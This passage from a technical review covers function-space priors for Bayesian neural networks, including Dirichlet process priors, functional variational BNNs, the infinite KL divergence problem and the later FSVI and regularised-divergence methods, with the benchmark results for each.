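
### Dirichlet process priors on the data distribution

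Two papers of October 2026 take the idea of artificial data further and put the prior on the distribution that generates the data. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, uses a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has a base measure $F_0$, the modeller's guess at how inputs and outputs are distributed, and a concentration $\alpha$, which says how many observations the guess is worth. After $n$ observations the posterior is again a Dirichlet process, centred on

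$$\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\,F_n+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,F_0,$$

where $F_n$ puts equal weight on each observed example.

To sample a function, the method draws a set of pseudo-observations from $F_0$, gives these and the real examples random weights that add up to one, and trains a network on the weighted loss. Repeating this with fresh draws gives several networks, which agree where real data dominate and disagree where they have fitted different invented labels. With $\alpha$ near zero, the pseudo-observations disappear and the method becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which only reweights the real data. $F_0$ can cover the whole input domain, so the method is not confined to the region near the boundary, as an NCP is. It also has no Gaussian target for the prediction at each input, although the invented labels may be Gaussian.

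The direct test of uncertainty used 300 training points on a ring in the plane, with an empty disc of radius 1 in the middle. The base measure spread 50 pseudo-observations evenly over a square containing the ring, so about six fell in the disc, with labels from $\mathcal N(0,1.5^2)$. Vashishtha measured disagreement among ten networks by the mutual information between the output and the choice of network. The score was 1.41 nats in the disc and 0.18 on the ring. An ordinary ensemble scored 0.29 and 0.06. Bayes by Backprop scored 0.07 and 0.09, so it was no more uncertain in the disc than on the ring. At the noise level of 0.3, 1.41 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 between the networks, so they reproduced most of the base measure's standard deviation of 1.5 in the disc. The comparison did not include an NCP or a GP prior, the closest alternatives.

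Most of the other evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent needs uncertainty to explore. In a task that rewards only one exact sequence of 20 choices, the method succeeded with all 10 seeds, after 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble with random prior functions. Without pseudo-observations, it never succeeded. But the rewards in the pseudo-observations had a mean of 0.5, and when Vashishtha replaced them with plain draws with mean zero, the agent failed. With pessimistic rewards, it also got stuck in 80% of runs on an easier task. The method's success therefore depends on optimism about the unknown as well as on uncertainty.

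The prior itself has two limitations. A posterior draw can put probability only where $F_0$ does or where data exist, so the base measure must cover the empty regions. Fifty points can cover a square in the plane, but not a space of images. The prior's share also shrinks as $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, even if none of the new data fall in the empty regions. It was about 3% in the ring test, and would be about 0.001% with $\alpha=10$ and the 700,000 flights. For reinforcement learning, Vashishtha replaced $n$ with a count that grows only when the agent meets surprising outcomes, so the result is no longer the exact posterior.

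The companion paper, Vashishtha (2026), *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, uses the same prior to bound the test error of classifiers, and it describes the choice of base measure for complex inputs as an open problem. Its bounds for convolutional networks on handwritten digits are around 9%, while a standard weight-based bound exceeds 900% for the largest network. The proof assumes that the posterior puts no probability where the prior puts none. This fails with a continuous base measure, because a distribution drawn from the prior gives any exact training example zero probability, while one drawn from the posterior gives it positive probability. This makes the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior infinite. Vashishtha computes the divergence on a finite partition of the data space, which gives a finite underestimate, so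 the stated guarantee does not follow. The experiments measure classification error and do not test uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

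## Functional variational BNNs: a Gaussian process as the prior

An NCP sets a target for one output at a time, so it cannot encode beliefs about how outputs at different inputs relate, for example that the function is smooth or repeats with a fixed period. The functional variational BNN (fBNN) of Sun and colleagues uses a GP as the prior, which can encode such beliefs through its kernel. Each weight still has its own independent Gaussian, as in Bayes by Backprop, but there is no prior on the weights. Training instead compares the functions the network produces with functions from the GP.

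Adding layers or units therefore doesn't change the prior. On the 20 points from $y=x^3$, the predictions of Bayes by Backprop changed drastically with depth, but the larger fBNNs made similar predictions. The smallest fBNN, with a single layer of 100 units, was too limited to produce varied functions.

### An evidence lower bound for functions

Let $p$ be the GP prior and $q$ the distribution over functions that results from sampling the network's weights. The functional ELBO has the same form as the ordinary one:

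$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(\mathcal D\mid f)]-\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p].$$

The difficulty is in the second term. A function has infinitely many values, and distributions over such objects have no densities in the usual sense, so nobody can compute the average of $\log q-\log p$ directly. Sun and colleagues proved that the divergence between two random functions is nevertheless the supremum, or least upper bound, of ordinary divergences at finite sets of inputs:

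$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\sup_{n,\;X\in\mathcal X^n}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(f^X)\,\big\|\,p(f^X)\big].$$

Here $X$ is a set of $n$ inputs, $f^X$ is the list of function values at those inputs, and the supremum is over input sets of every finite size. The proof uses the fact that every event with a defined probability depends on the random function's values at only countably many inputs. The KL divergence is a supremum over ways of dividing the possible outcomes into finitely many events. Each division therefore involves only countably many inputs, and finite subsets of those inputs give divergences arbitrarily close to the full value.

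Adding a point to $X$ can never lower the divergence, because seeing more values cannot make two distributions harder to tell apart. Any particular finite set therefore gives an underestimate of the penalty, and the objective comes out too high. If $X$ contains every training input, though, the objective is still a valid lower bound:

$$\mathcal L_X(q)=\log p(\mathcal D)-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(f^X)\,\big\|\,p(f^X\mid\mathcal D)\big].$$

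Raising it then brings the network's outputs at $X$ closer to the exact GP posterior. Sun and colleagues also show that if $q$ could be any GP, the best $q$ would be the exact posterior, as long as each set has at least two random points besides the training inputs. A single random point would determine the variances at new inputs but not the covariances between them. A network cannot represent every GP, and including every training input at each step is impractical with a large data set.

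### Why adversarial measurement points failed

The supremum suggests a game in which one optimiser adjusts the network to raise the objective while another moves the measurement points to lower it, as in a generative adversarial network. Sun and colleagues tried this, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. The points with the largest divergence tend to lie close to the training data, because the data have changed the prior belief most there. When all the measurement points are in that region, the objective does not make the network follow the prior elsewhere.

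The earlier example with one training point shows how strong this effect is. At the training point, the exact posterior has mean 1.98 and variance 0.01, and its divergence from the prior is about 3.8. At distance 3, the posterior has almost returned to the prior, and the divergence is about 0.0002. An appendix to the fBNN work proves more generally that, for an exact posterior, the divergence from the prior over the whole input space equals the divergence at the training inputs alone. Once an optimiser searching for the largest divergence has found the training inputs, no other points can give it a larger value.

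Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the search with random sampling. Each measurement set combines some training inputs with points drawn uniformly from a box around the data. If a coordinate ranges from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$ in the training data and $d$ is the difference, the box covers

$$\left[x_{\min}-\tfrac d2,\;x_{\max}+\tfrac d2\right]$$

along that coordinate, half the data range beyond each side. This reaches much further than the noise in an NCP usually does. It also covers gaps inside the data, which an NCP with small noise may miss.

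The box is twice as wide as the data in each coordinate, so half the random points fall within the data range with one input variable, but only 1 in 256 with eight. Most random points in a typical regression problem are therefore outside the range in at least one coordinate. They are also very sparse, since some experiments used only five per step. No measurement points fall outside the box, so training never enforces the prior there.

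### The training procedure

Before training the network, Sun and colleagues usually fit the GP's hyperparameters, such as the length scale and the prior variance, by maximising the marginal likelihood on subsets of the training data. They then keep the fitted GP fixed as the prior. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a few random points from the box. Together their inputs form the measurement set.
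2. Sample several settings of the weights, and compute the network's outputs at the whole measurement set for each. Each setting gives one sampled function.
3. Compute the gradient of the log likelihood on the batch.
4. Estimate the gradient of the KL divergence between the sampled outputs and the GP prior at the measurement set.
5. Combine the two gradients and update the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

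One setting of the weights serves all the inputs in a measurement set, so the spread between the sampled functions represents epistemic uncertainty.

In the last step, if the likelihood term is an average over the batch, the functional ELBO multiplies the divergence by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Sun and colleagues instead use $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size, because a finite measurement set underestimates the divergence and a larger factor helps to control overfitting. In their largest experiment, with 193,280 training examples and batches of 500, this gives the divergence nearly 400 times the weight it has in the ELBO. With this weighting, as in an NCP, the prior's influence no longer fades as data accumulate.

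### Estimating the gradient from samples

Step 4 is the hard one. Write $\phi$ for the means and standard deviations of the weights, and $\xi$ for the random noise that turns them into a sampled function. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\nabla_\phi f^X\,\big(\nabla_f\log q(f^X)-\nabla_f\log p(f^X)\big)\Big].$$

Backpropagation computes the factor $\nabla_\phi f^X$. For a GP with zero mean, $\nabla_f\log p(f^X)$ is $-K^{-1}f^X$. The remaining term, $\nabla_f\log q(f^X)$, has no closed form, because the density of the outputs depends on every weight setting that could have produced them.

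Shi, Sun and Zhu (2018), in *A Spectral Approach to Gradient Estimation for Implicit Distributions*, showed how to estimate such a gradient from samples alone. Their spectral Stein gradient estimator uses an identity that follows from integration by parts. In one dimension, for a smooth function $h$ whose product with $q$ vanishes at infinity,

$$\mathbb E_q\big[h(z)\,(\log q)'(z)\big]=-\mathbb E_q\big[h'(z)\big].$$

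The unknown gradient appears only on the left, and anyone with samples from $q$ can approximate the average on the right. Now suppose that $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$ are functions that are orthonormal under $q$, so that the average of $\psi_i\psi_j$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient is a weighted sum of them, and by the identity the weight of $\psi_j$ is $-\mathbb E_q[\psi_j'(z)]$. The estimator takes the $\psi_j$ to be eigenfunctions of an RBF kernel and approximates them from the matrix of kernel values between the samples. (This kernel measures the similarity of sampled output lists, and has nothing to do with the kernel of the GP prior.)

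The estimator keeps only the leading eigenfunctions. Keeping too few biases the gradient, while keeping too many makes it noisy. With $M$ samples of dimension $d$, the computation grows as $M^3+M^2d$. In an fBNN, $d$ is the number of measurement points.

With six eigenfunctions and 100 samples from a standard Gaussian, the estimate was close to the true gradient, $-z$, where the samples were dense. Shi and colleagues also used the estimator to train a small BNN on 20 noisy points from $y=x^3$. With independent Gaussians on the weights, the predictions resembled those of Bayes by Backprop. With a more flexible distribution over the weights, the network underestimated the uncertainty in the middle region compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In slides for a University of Toronto course, Shi and Zhu (2021) (not the Shi and Zhu who developed the estimator) attribute this underestimate to the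 estimator. The similarity to Bayes by Backprop is some evidence against that explanation, since those two runs differed mainly in how they obtained the gradient. The variational approximation may be the cause instead.

### Extrapolating a periodic curve

The clearest demonstration of the prior at work has 20 training inputs between $-2$ and $-0.5$ and between 0.5 and 2, with outputs $y=2\sin(4x)$ plus noise of variance 0.04. Sun and colleagues compared an RBF kernel with a kernel that adds a periodic part:

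$$k(x,x')=k_{\text{RBF}}(x,x')+\beta^2\exp\!\left[-\frac{2}{\lambda^2}\,\sin^2\frac{\pi r}{T}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two inputs, $T$ is the period, and $\beta^2$ and $\lambda$ are the variance and length scale of the periodic part. That part has the same value at distances 0, $T$, $2T$ and so on, so an observation is as informative about this part of the function one period away as it is nearby. The network had five hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, an architecture that has no built-in periodicity and is poorly suited to smooth curves. Its measurement set was all 20 training inputs and 40 random points from $-5$ to 5.

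With either kernel, the fBNN's predictions were very similar to those of the exact GP with the same kernel, though its uncertainty was slightly too small. With the periodic kernel, it continued the wave beyond the data. Bayes by Backprop did not even fit the training points. It did fit them when Sun and colleagues scaled its KL term down by a factor of 1,000, but it still did not extrapolate sensibly. The fBNN's extrapolation must therefore have come from the GP prior, not the network. The test provides no evidence about inputs beyond $\pm5$, where training never enforced the prior.

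The results were similar for atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The models were trained on data from 1958 to 2003 and predicted concentrations up to 2048. The fBNN closely matched the exact GP on the long-term trend and the yearly cycle, while Bayes by Backprop missed the cycle and gave no meaningful error bars. Here too, the random measurement points covered the whole prediction period. Sun and colleagues judged the extrapolations by eye, not against later observations.

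A periodic kernel is useful for extrapolation, but by design it keeps part of the uncertainty low far from the data, so it can make the model worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The kernel must also suit the data. Shi and Zhu reproduced the periodic experiment, then tried data with a periodic and a linear component, which the sum of a periodic and a linear kernel should represent easily. They used this case to warn that an fBNN's performance depends heavily on the accuracy of the GP fitted beforehand.

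The method also works with non-Gaussian priors that can be sampled, because the spectral estimator can supply both gradients. With priors over piecewise constant and piecewise linear functions, and training data only at the two ends of an interval, the fBNN produced functions of roughly the right shape. However, its samples did not seem to capture the full range of functions that could explain the data, which is a mild form of overconfidence in a gap between training points, where a function prior should help most.

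### Regression benchmarks

Sun and colleagues compared fBNNs with Bayes by Backprop and with Noisy K-FAC, a variational method that also models correlations between weights. They used five small data sets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of test problems, and every network had one hidden layer of 50 units. The scores are average log likelihoods on test data (the NLPD with its sign reversed), so higher is better.

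| Data set | Bayes by Backprop | Noisy K-FAC | fBNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.602 | −2.446 | −2.301 |
| Concrete | −3.149 | −3.039 | −3.096 |
| Energy | −1.500 | −1.421 | −0.684 |
| Wine | −0.977 | −0.969 | −1.040 |
| Yacht | −2.408 | −2.316 | −1.033 |

The gains on Energy and Yacht are large. On Energy, the fBNN assigned the true outputs about 2.3 times the probability density that Bayes by Backprop did (geometric mean over the test points). On Wine, the fBNN was the worst of the three in both log likelihood and RMSE, with an RMSE of 0.673 against 0.643 for Bayes by Backprop. The order on Wine may depend on the set-up. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, reran the fBNN and Bayes by Backprop on Wine and found the fBNN slightly ahead, with a log likelihood of −1.215 against −1.248.

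With more data, the advantage mostly disappeared. On five data sets of about 12,000 to 242,000 examples, using one hidden layer of 100 units, the fBNN's log likelihood was better than that of Bayes by Backprop on two, equal on one, and worse on two. The prior also made little difference when Hafner and colleagues trained on all the flight data.

The fBNN's advantage over Bayes by Backprop was clearest in large networks. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm data set with 8,192 examples, Bayes by Backprop's log likelihood fell from 1.191 with two layers of 100 units to −0.279 with five layers of 500, while the fBNN's only fell from 1.151 to 1.144. An approximate GP with 1,000 summary points scored higher than both, at 1.241. On the largest data set, with 242,000 examples, the same kind of GP scored −4.557, below the −2.973 of an fBNN with five layers of 100 units, because 1,000 points could not represent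 so much data. An fBNN is therefore most attractive when there is too much data for a GP, although its prior has the most effect when data are scarce.

### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information, chooses an action and receives a reward, but never learns what reward the other actions would have given, so it has to try uncertain actions to learn about them. Sun and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one function from the posterior and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that function. If the posterior is overconfident, the agent draws nearly the same function every time and stops exploring too early.

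The score is the reward lost compared with the best actions, scaled so that choosing at random scores 100. Across six tasks, the best fBNN averaged 40.9, while Bayes by Backprop averaged 52.7 with 50 hidden units and 66.2 with 500. The fBNNs had one to three layers of 50 or 500 units, and all of them averaged between 40.9 and 45.0.

Sun and colleagues write that fBNNs won "by a wide margin", which is true against Bayes by Backprop but not against all the methods tested. The multi-task GP used as the fBNN's prior averaged 41.7 on its own, as did dropout, a much simpler method that switches off random units. With two more tasks, the best fBNN averaged 44.2, the GP 46.5 and dropout 48.3. On one of the added tasks, Wheel, the fBNNs scored between 55 and 69, while a Bayesian linear model scored 34. The bandit results support the claim that a function prior makes variational training less sensitive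 to network size, but they give little reason to prefer the fBNN to its GP prior when the GP is computationally feasible.

### The true divergence is infinite

Sun and colleagues mention that the divergence between the network and the prior may be infinite. In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved that it is infinite for essentially every network in common use when the prior is a non-degenerate GP, such as one with an RBF kernel. A GP is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which the covariance matrix of its outputs has full rank, which means that no output is an exact linear combination of the others.

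A network with one random weight, $f(x)=wx$, shows why the KL divergence between a network and a GP prior can be infinite. Its outputs at $x=1$ and $x=2$ are $w$ and $2w$, so whatever the distribution of $w$, the pair lies on the line where the second output is twice the first. Under a GP with an RBF kernel, the pair has a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution over the whole plane, which gives the line probability zero because a line has no area. The network puts all its probability on that line, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. By the supremum theorem, two such points are enough to make the divergence between the whole functions infinite too.

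The same argument applies to a network with $k$ weights and $k+1$ inputs. Its $k+1$ outputs vary in only $k$ directions, so they lie on a surface with zero volume in $(k+1)$-dimensional space. The proof requires the outputs to change at a bounded rate within any small region of weights, which holds for networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations. The divergence is infinite in both directions, so swapping its arguments, as Hafner and colleagues did, would not help.

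Using a network as the prior does not always help either. Burt and colleagues proved that the divergence between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer is also infinite if they have different numbers of units and the distributions over their weights have densities. With probability one, a network with ten units has ten kinks along a line through the input space, and a network with eleven units has eleven. The divergence is finite if both networks have the same architecture and their weight distributions have finite divergence, but then the prior is a weight prior again.

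The functional ELBO for a network with a GP prior is therefore minus infinity for every setting of $\phi$, so it cannot be used to compare settings. The KL divergence is infinite even when functions drawn from the network and the GP look the same in plots. Burt and colleagues point to models with finitely many parameters that approximate GPs very well. Fortuin reports a proposal to use the Wasserstein distance instead. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* still presents the infinite divergence as the obstacle that later methods have to overcome, for example with objectives that stay finite.

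### Why training works anyway

An fBNN never computes the infinite quantity. The general proof requires more measurement points than weights, but the periodic experiment used only 60 for a network with about a million weights. Burt and colleagues note that the objective may be finite when computed on a finite set of measurement points, even if the full objective is not.

Using few measurement points does not fully protect ReLU networks from an infinite divergence. With one input variable, a ReLU network's function is made of straight segments, and there is always some probability, however small, that three measurement points fall on the same segment. The RBF prior gives probability zero to three points on the curve lying exactly on a line, so the exact divergence is infinite even with only three measurement points. The spectral estimator does not detect this because it fits a smooth gradient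 to a limited number of samples.

Adding noise removes the problem more thoroughly. Sun and colleagues add small independent Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to the function values from both the network and the prior. They did this because the GP's kernel matrix caused numerical instability. For the prior, the noise amounts to replacing $K$ with $K+\gamma^2I$. It also spreads the network's outputs off their thin surface, so the divergence at any finite set of inputs becomes finite. Cinquin and Bamler argue that the infinite divergence explains the instability.

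In the two-point example, the divergence grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Let $w$ be a standard Gaussian, and let the prior have an RBF kernel with variance and length scale 1. The divergence is about 2.3 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01, and 6.9 at 0.001. Each tenfold cut adds about 2.3, so the value depends on the noise level, which is arbitrary.

The gradient can still be useful, because the part of the divergence that grows is the same for every reasonable distribution of $w$. If $w$ has standard deviation $s$, the divergence is smallest at about $s=0.50$ for all three noise levels. But adding a third measurement point at $x=3$ lowers the best $s$ to about 0.33. The network's uncertainty therefore depends both on the prior and on where and how densely training enforces it.

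### A benchmark with a known answer

A method can score well on test data without approximating the posterior well, because errors in the inference can compensate for errors in the model. Burt and colleagues therefore proposed Bayesian linear regression as a benchmark. The model is $y=w^{\top}\varphi(x)+\varepsilon$, with fixed features $\varphi$, Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, so its posterior has an exact formula. If the features are linearly independent, different weights give different functions. The divergence between two distributions over functions then equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights, which is finite and easy to compute.

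This let them add the approximations in an fBNN one at a time. They trained first with the exact divergence, then with a fixed measurement set, then with a new random set at each step, and finally with random sets plus the spectral estimator. They left out the extra weight that Sun and colleagues put on the divergence.

The first test had 20 features and 40 noisy data points in two clusters. Each measurement set had ten points, half of them from the data. The methods that used finite sets all tended to overfit. Burt and colleagues showed that, with a fixed set, this happens because the prior constrains the weights only in directions that change the outputs at the measurement points. Ten points can constrain at most ten of the 20 directions, and in the others the fitted mean follows the data, as in maximum likelihood. Drawing a new random set at each step eventually covers more directions,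 but each step still underestimates the full divergence.

On UCI data, with 100 features and 80 measurement points, random measurement sets usually gave a closer match to the true posterior than the other approximations. The spectral estimator tended to make the match worse, and on Boston and Concrete it led to a much larger divergence from the true posterior. The true divergence is finite in this benchmark, so the overfitting comes from replacing the supremum with an average over small sets, not from an infinite divergence. The extra weight in the original method may offset some of the overfitting, but the benchmark did not test this.

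### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Cinquin and Bamler measured how well an fBNN's uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which Sun and colleagues did not. They used epistemic uncertainty to classify inputs as familiar or OOD. The table shows the accuracy on the five regression data sets that were small enough for an exact GP. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Data set | Bayes by Backprop | fBNN | Exact GP |
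|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.563 | 0.594 | 0.952 |
| Concrete | 0.605 | 0.583 | 0.933 |
| Energy | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Wine | 0.542 | 0.517 | 0.787 |
| Yacht | 0.642 | 0.604 | 0.787 |

The fBNN was about as good as Bayes by Backprop, and far behind the exact GP on every data set. It evidently lost much of the GP prior's protection during training. The network's architecture cannot fully explain this loss, because a linearised network with the same architecture reached 0.893 on Boston when trained on Cinquin and Bamler's finite objective.

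The test scores did not reveal this. On Boston, the fBNN had a higher log likelihood than the exact GP on ordinary test data (−0.571 versus −1.594). A model can therefore predict better than the GP on familiar inputs while being much worse at recognising when an input is unfamiliar.

On images, the fBNN detected OOD inputs more accurately than Bayes by Backprop in one case, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Bayes by Backprop had an accuracy of 0.805, while the fBNN reached 0.925 with random measurement points and 0.975 with images of Japanese characters as measurement points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the fBNN scored 0.894 and 0.891 with the same two choices of measurement points, below the 0.928 of Bayes by Backprop.

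## Variational methods that keep the divergence finite

The KL divergence between an fBNN and its GP prior is infinite because a network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, and the GP gives that subset zero probability. Researchers have made the divergence finite either by choosing priors that put all their probability on that subset or by keeping the GP and changing how they measure its distance from the network.

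### A prior made from the same network

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, put an independent Gaussian on every weight and take as their prior the functions that result when those weights go through the network they are training. They call the method function-space variational inference (FSVI). The posterior and the prior now use the same map from weights to functions, so

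$$\mathrm{KL}[q(f)\,\|\,p(f)]\le\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)].$$

This is the data processing inequality. The weights determine the function, so they carry at least as much information as the function does about which distribution they came from. The right-hand side is the divergence between two Gaussians over finitely many weights, which is finite as long as no variance is zero. It also bounds the divergence at every set of measurement points, however large.

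In the one-weight network $f(x)=wx$, suppose the prior on $w$ is a standard Gaussian and the posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both distributions put all their probability on straight lines through the origin. The divergence between them is 0.32 whether it is measured at one point or a thousand. If the prior is replaced with an RBF prior, the divergence is infinite at two points.

The drawback is that a modeller can specify the prior only through a weight variance, not through an RBF kernel, a period or a length scale. Cinquin and Bamler object that the method therefore has the same difficulty with specifying priors as any method with a prior on weights.

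It does improve on Bayes by Backprop in other ways. Changing the weights without changing the function, for example by doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it, can change a divergence on weights but not a divergence on functions. The modeller can also decide where the network should return to the prior by choosing the measurement points. For their uncertainty experiments, Rudner and colleagues set the weight prior so that predictions at these points would be highly uncertain.

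### Comparing Gaussians at measurement points

Nobody can write down the density of the functions that a random network produces. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still describes this as a central computational difficulty of inference in function space. Rudner and colleagues avoid the problem by linearising the network in its weights. As with the Laplace approximation, this makes the outputs at a set of points $X$ Gaussian, with mean $f(X;m)$ and covariance $J(X;m)\,S\,J(X;m)^{\top}$, where $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the weights and $J$ is the same matrix of derivatives. They linearise under both the posterior and the prior, each around its own mean. The KL divergence between the two resulting Gaussians has an exact formula, so no spectral estimator is needed.

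With millions of weights, even $JSJ^{\top}$ takes a lot of computation. The experiments therefore use the full formula only for the last layer and represent the uncertainty in all earlier layers by a single random draw. The method linearises the network only to compute the divergence. The likelihood and the final predictions come from the original network.

The method must also approximate the supremum over all measurement sets. At each training step, it draws several sets at random and uses the one with the largest divergence. Rudner and colleagues call this estimate crude. Unlike the adversarial search that failed for the fBNN, random sampling cannot drift towards the training data, because the modeller fixes the distribution of the points.

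These approximations weaken the guarantee. The inequality holds only when both distributions use the same map from weights to functions. Linearising around two different means gives two different maps, so the divergence can be infinite again with enough measurement points. With fewer measurement points than last-layer weights, both covariance matrices normally have full rank and the computed value is finite. Linearisation is also most accurate when the weight variances are small, but a prior meant to express great uncertainty needs large ones. Cinquin and Bamler report that rounding errors alone can make the computation unstable, and that FSVI adds a little noise to the covariance matrices to prevent this.

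### Results depend on the measurement points

Rudner and colleagues trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and tested whether each classifier's uncertainty separated test images in its own data set from images in other data sets. They used MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters as the unfamiliar images for the Fashion-MNIST classifier, and photographed house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives AUROC.

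| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Fashion-MNIST against NotMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 0.870 | 0.749 | 0.947 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.931 | 0.889 | 0.921 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.892 | 0.832 | 0.980 |
| FSVI, single-colour images as measurement points | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| FSVI, real images as measurement points | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.981 |

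The program makes a single-colour image by filling each colour channel with a pixel value picked at random from the training data. These images look nothing like digits, letters or house numbers, yet they raised AUROC on the clothing task well above the ordinary network's. The lead over the best alternatives was small, since a Laplace approximation reached 0.956 against MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the single-colour images made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.947, which is within the error bars.

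The real images were KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, for the clothing classifier and CIFAR-100, photographs of 100 kinds of object, for the CIFAR-10 classifier. KMNIST closely resembles the unfamiliar test sets, which also consist of small grey images of single characters, so learning to be uncertain about Japanese characters prepares a network well for digits. CIFAR-100 is much closer to the training photographs than to house numbers, so the rise from 0.948 to 0.981 on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that the uncertainty spreads to new kinds of image. But the baselines never saw these extra images, so some of the improvement over them may come from the additional data rather than the prior.

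Accuracy did not fall. On Fashion-MNIST it was 93.5% with KMNIST points, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it was 93.6%, compared with 93.2%. An ensemble of ordinary networks was more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 95.1%.

In regression, Rudner and colleagues compared FSVI with the published fBNN results on six UCI data sets, and FSVI had the higher log likelihood on five. The gain on Energy and Yacht was about as large as the error bars, and FSVI was clearly worse on Boston (−3.150 against −2.301). When Cinquin and Bamler ran both methods themselves on eleven data sets, the fBNN had the higher log likelihood on eight, so the ranking evidently depends on details of training.

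Rudner and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retina photographs from the United States, and used the networks' uncertainty to decide which cases a doctor should review. They tested the networks on American photographs and on photographs from India taken with different equipment. On the American images, FSVI separated sick from healthy eyes with an AUROC of 0.885, which rose to 0.943 on the remaining images when doctors took the 70% with the most uncertain predictions. On the Indian images, the same referral lowered FSVI's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.772, although its accuracy rose slightly, and raised the AUROC of Bayes by Backprop from 0.914 to 0.930. Under this shift, FSVI's most confident predictions included many wrongly ranked images, and Bayes by Backprop, which uses a plain weight prior, gave more useful uncertainty.

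### An empirical prior for a single network

A follow-up drops the divergence between functions and puts the Gaussian belief about outputs into the prior on the weights. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, begin with an auxiliary problem in which every measurement point has the invented label zero. They combine a Gaussian likelihood for these labels with an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights, and use the resulting posterior as the prior for the real task. They call this an empirical prior. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

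$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_k f_k^{\top}K^{-1}f_k+\frac{\tau_w}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad K=hh^{\top}+I.$$

Here $f_k$ lists the values of the network's $k$-th output at the measurement points, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_w$ set the strength of the two penalties. The matrix $h$ holds the last-layer features of a network with fixed weights, either random or pretrained. The first term pulls the outputs towards zero jointly, because under $K$ the outputs at points with similar features are correlated. The second term is weight decay.

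Training fixes the variance of each weight at a value such as $10^{-20}$, so it finds practically a single setting of the weights. The network therefore has no epistemic uncertainty in the sense of disagreement between plausible networks. This matters less in a classifier, because zero scores for every class give equal probabilities. In regression, the same penalty would return predictions to the data mean without widening the error bars.

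*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* uses a similar construction but keeps a distribution over the weights. It adds a penalty $R(w)$ on the network's outputs, with strength $\lambda$, to the usual objective. This is equivalent to replacing the weight prior $p(w)$ with one proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-\lambda R(w)}$. The KL divergences in the objective compare distributions over the weights and over the initial state, not over functions, so the infinite divergence does not arise. The output constraints of Yang and colleagues have the same form.

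With the empirical prior and CIFAR-100 images again as measurement points, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.994, compared with 0.930 for ordinary training and 0.990 for FSVI. On Fashion-MNIST, with KMNIST images as measurement points, it was 0.999, compared with 0.949 for ordinary training and 0.980 for FSVI. It is unclear whether the unfamiliar images in the Fashion-MNIST test came from KMNIST, as the paper's text says, or from MNIST, as the results caption says. If they came from KMNIST, the network had already been trained to be uncertain about images from the data set used to test it. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training on both tasks. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the prior raised AUROC against SVHN from 0.963 to 0.989.

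### A regularised divergence for a Gaussian process prior

Cinquin and Bamler keep the GP prior and replace the KL divergence. The prior can use any kernel whose variance has a finite average over the input region. They also linearise the network, so the posterior over functions is a GP with mean $f(x;m)$ and covariance $J(x;m)\,S\,J(x';m)^{\top}$. Unlike Rudner and colleagues, they use the linearised network in the likelihood too, which they found more stable.

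A covariance operator is the counterpart of a covariance matrix for whole functions. Write $m_1$ and $C_1$ for the mean function and covariance operator of the network, and $m_2$ and $C_2$ for those of the GP prior. For a fixed $\gamma>0$, the regularised KL divergence is

$$\begin{aligned}D^{\gamma}_{\mathrm{KL}}={}&\tfrac12\big\langle m_1-m_2,\,(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(m_1-m_2)\big\rangle\\&+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big[(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(C_1+\gamma I)-I\big]\\&-\tfrac12\log\det\big[(C_2+\gamma I)^{-1}(C_1+\gamma I)\big],\end{aligned}$$

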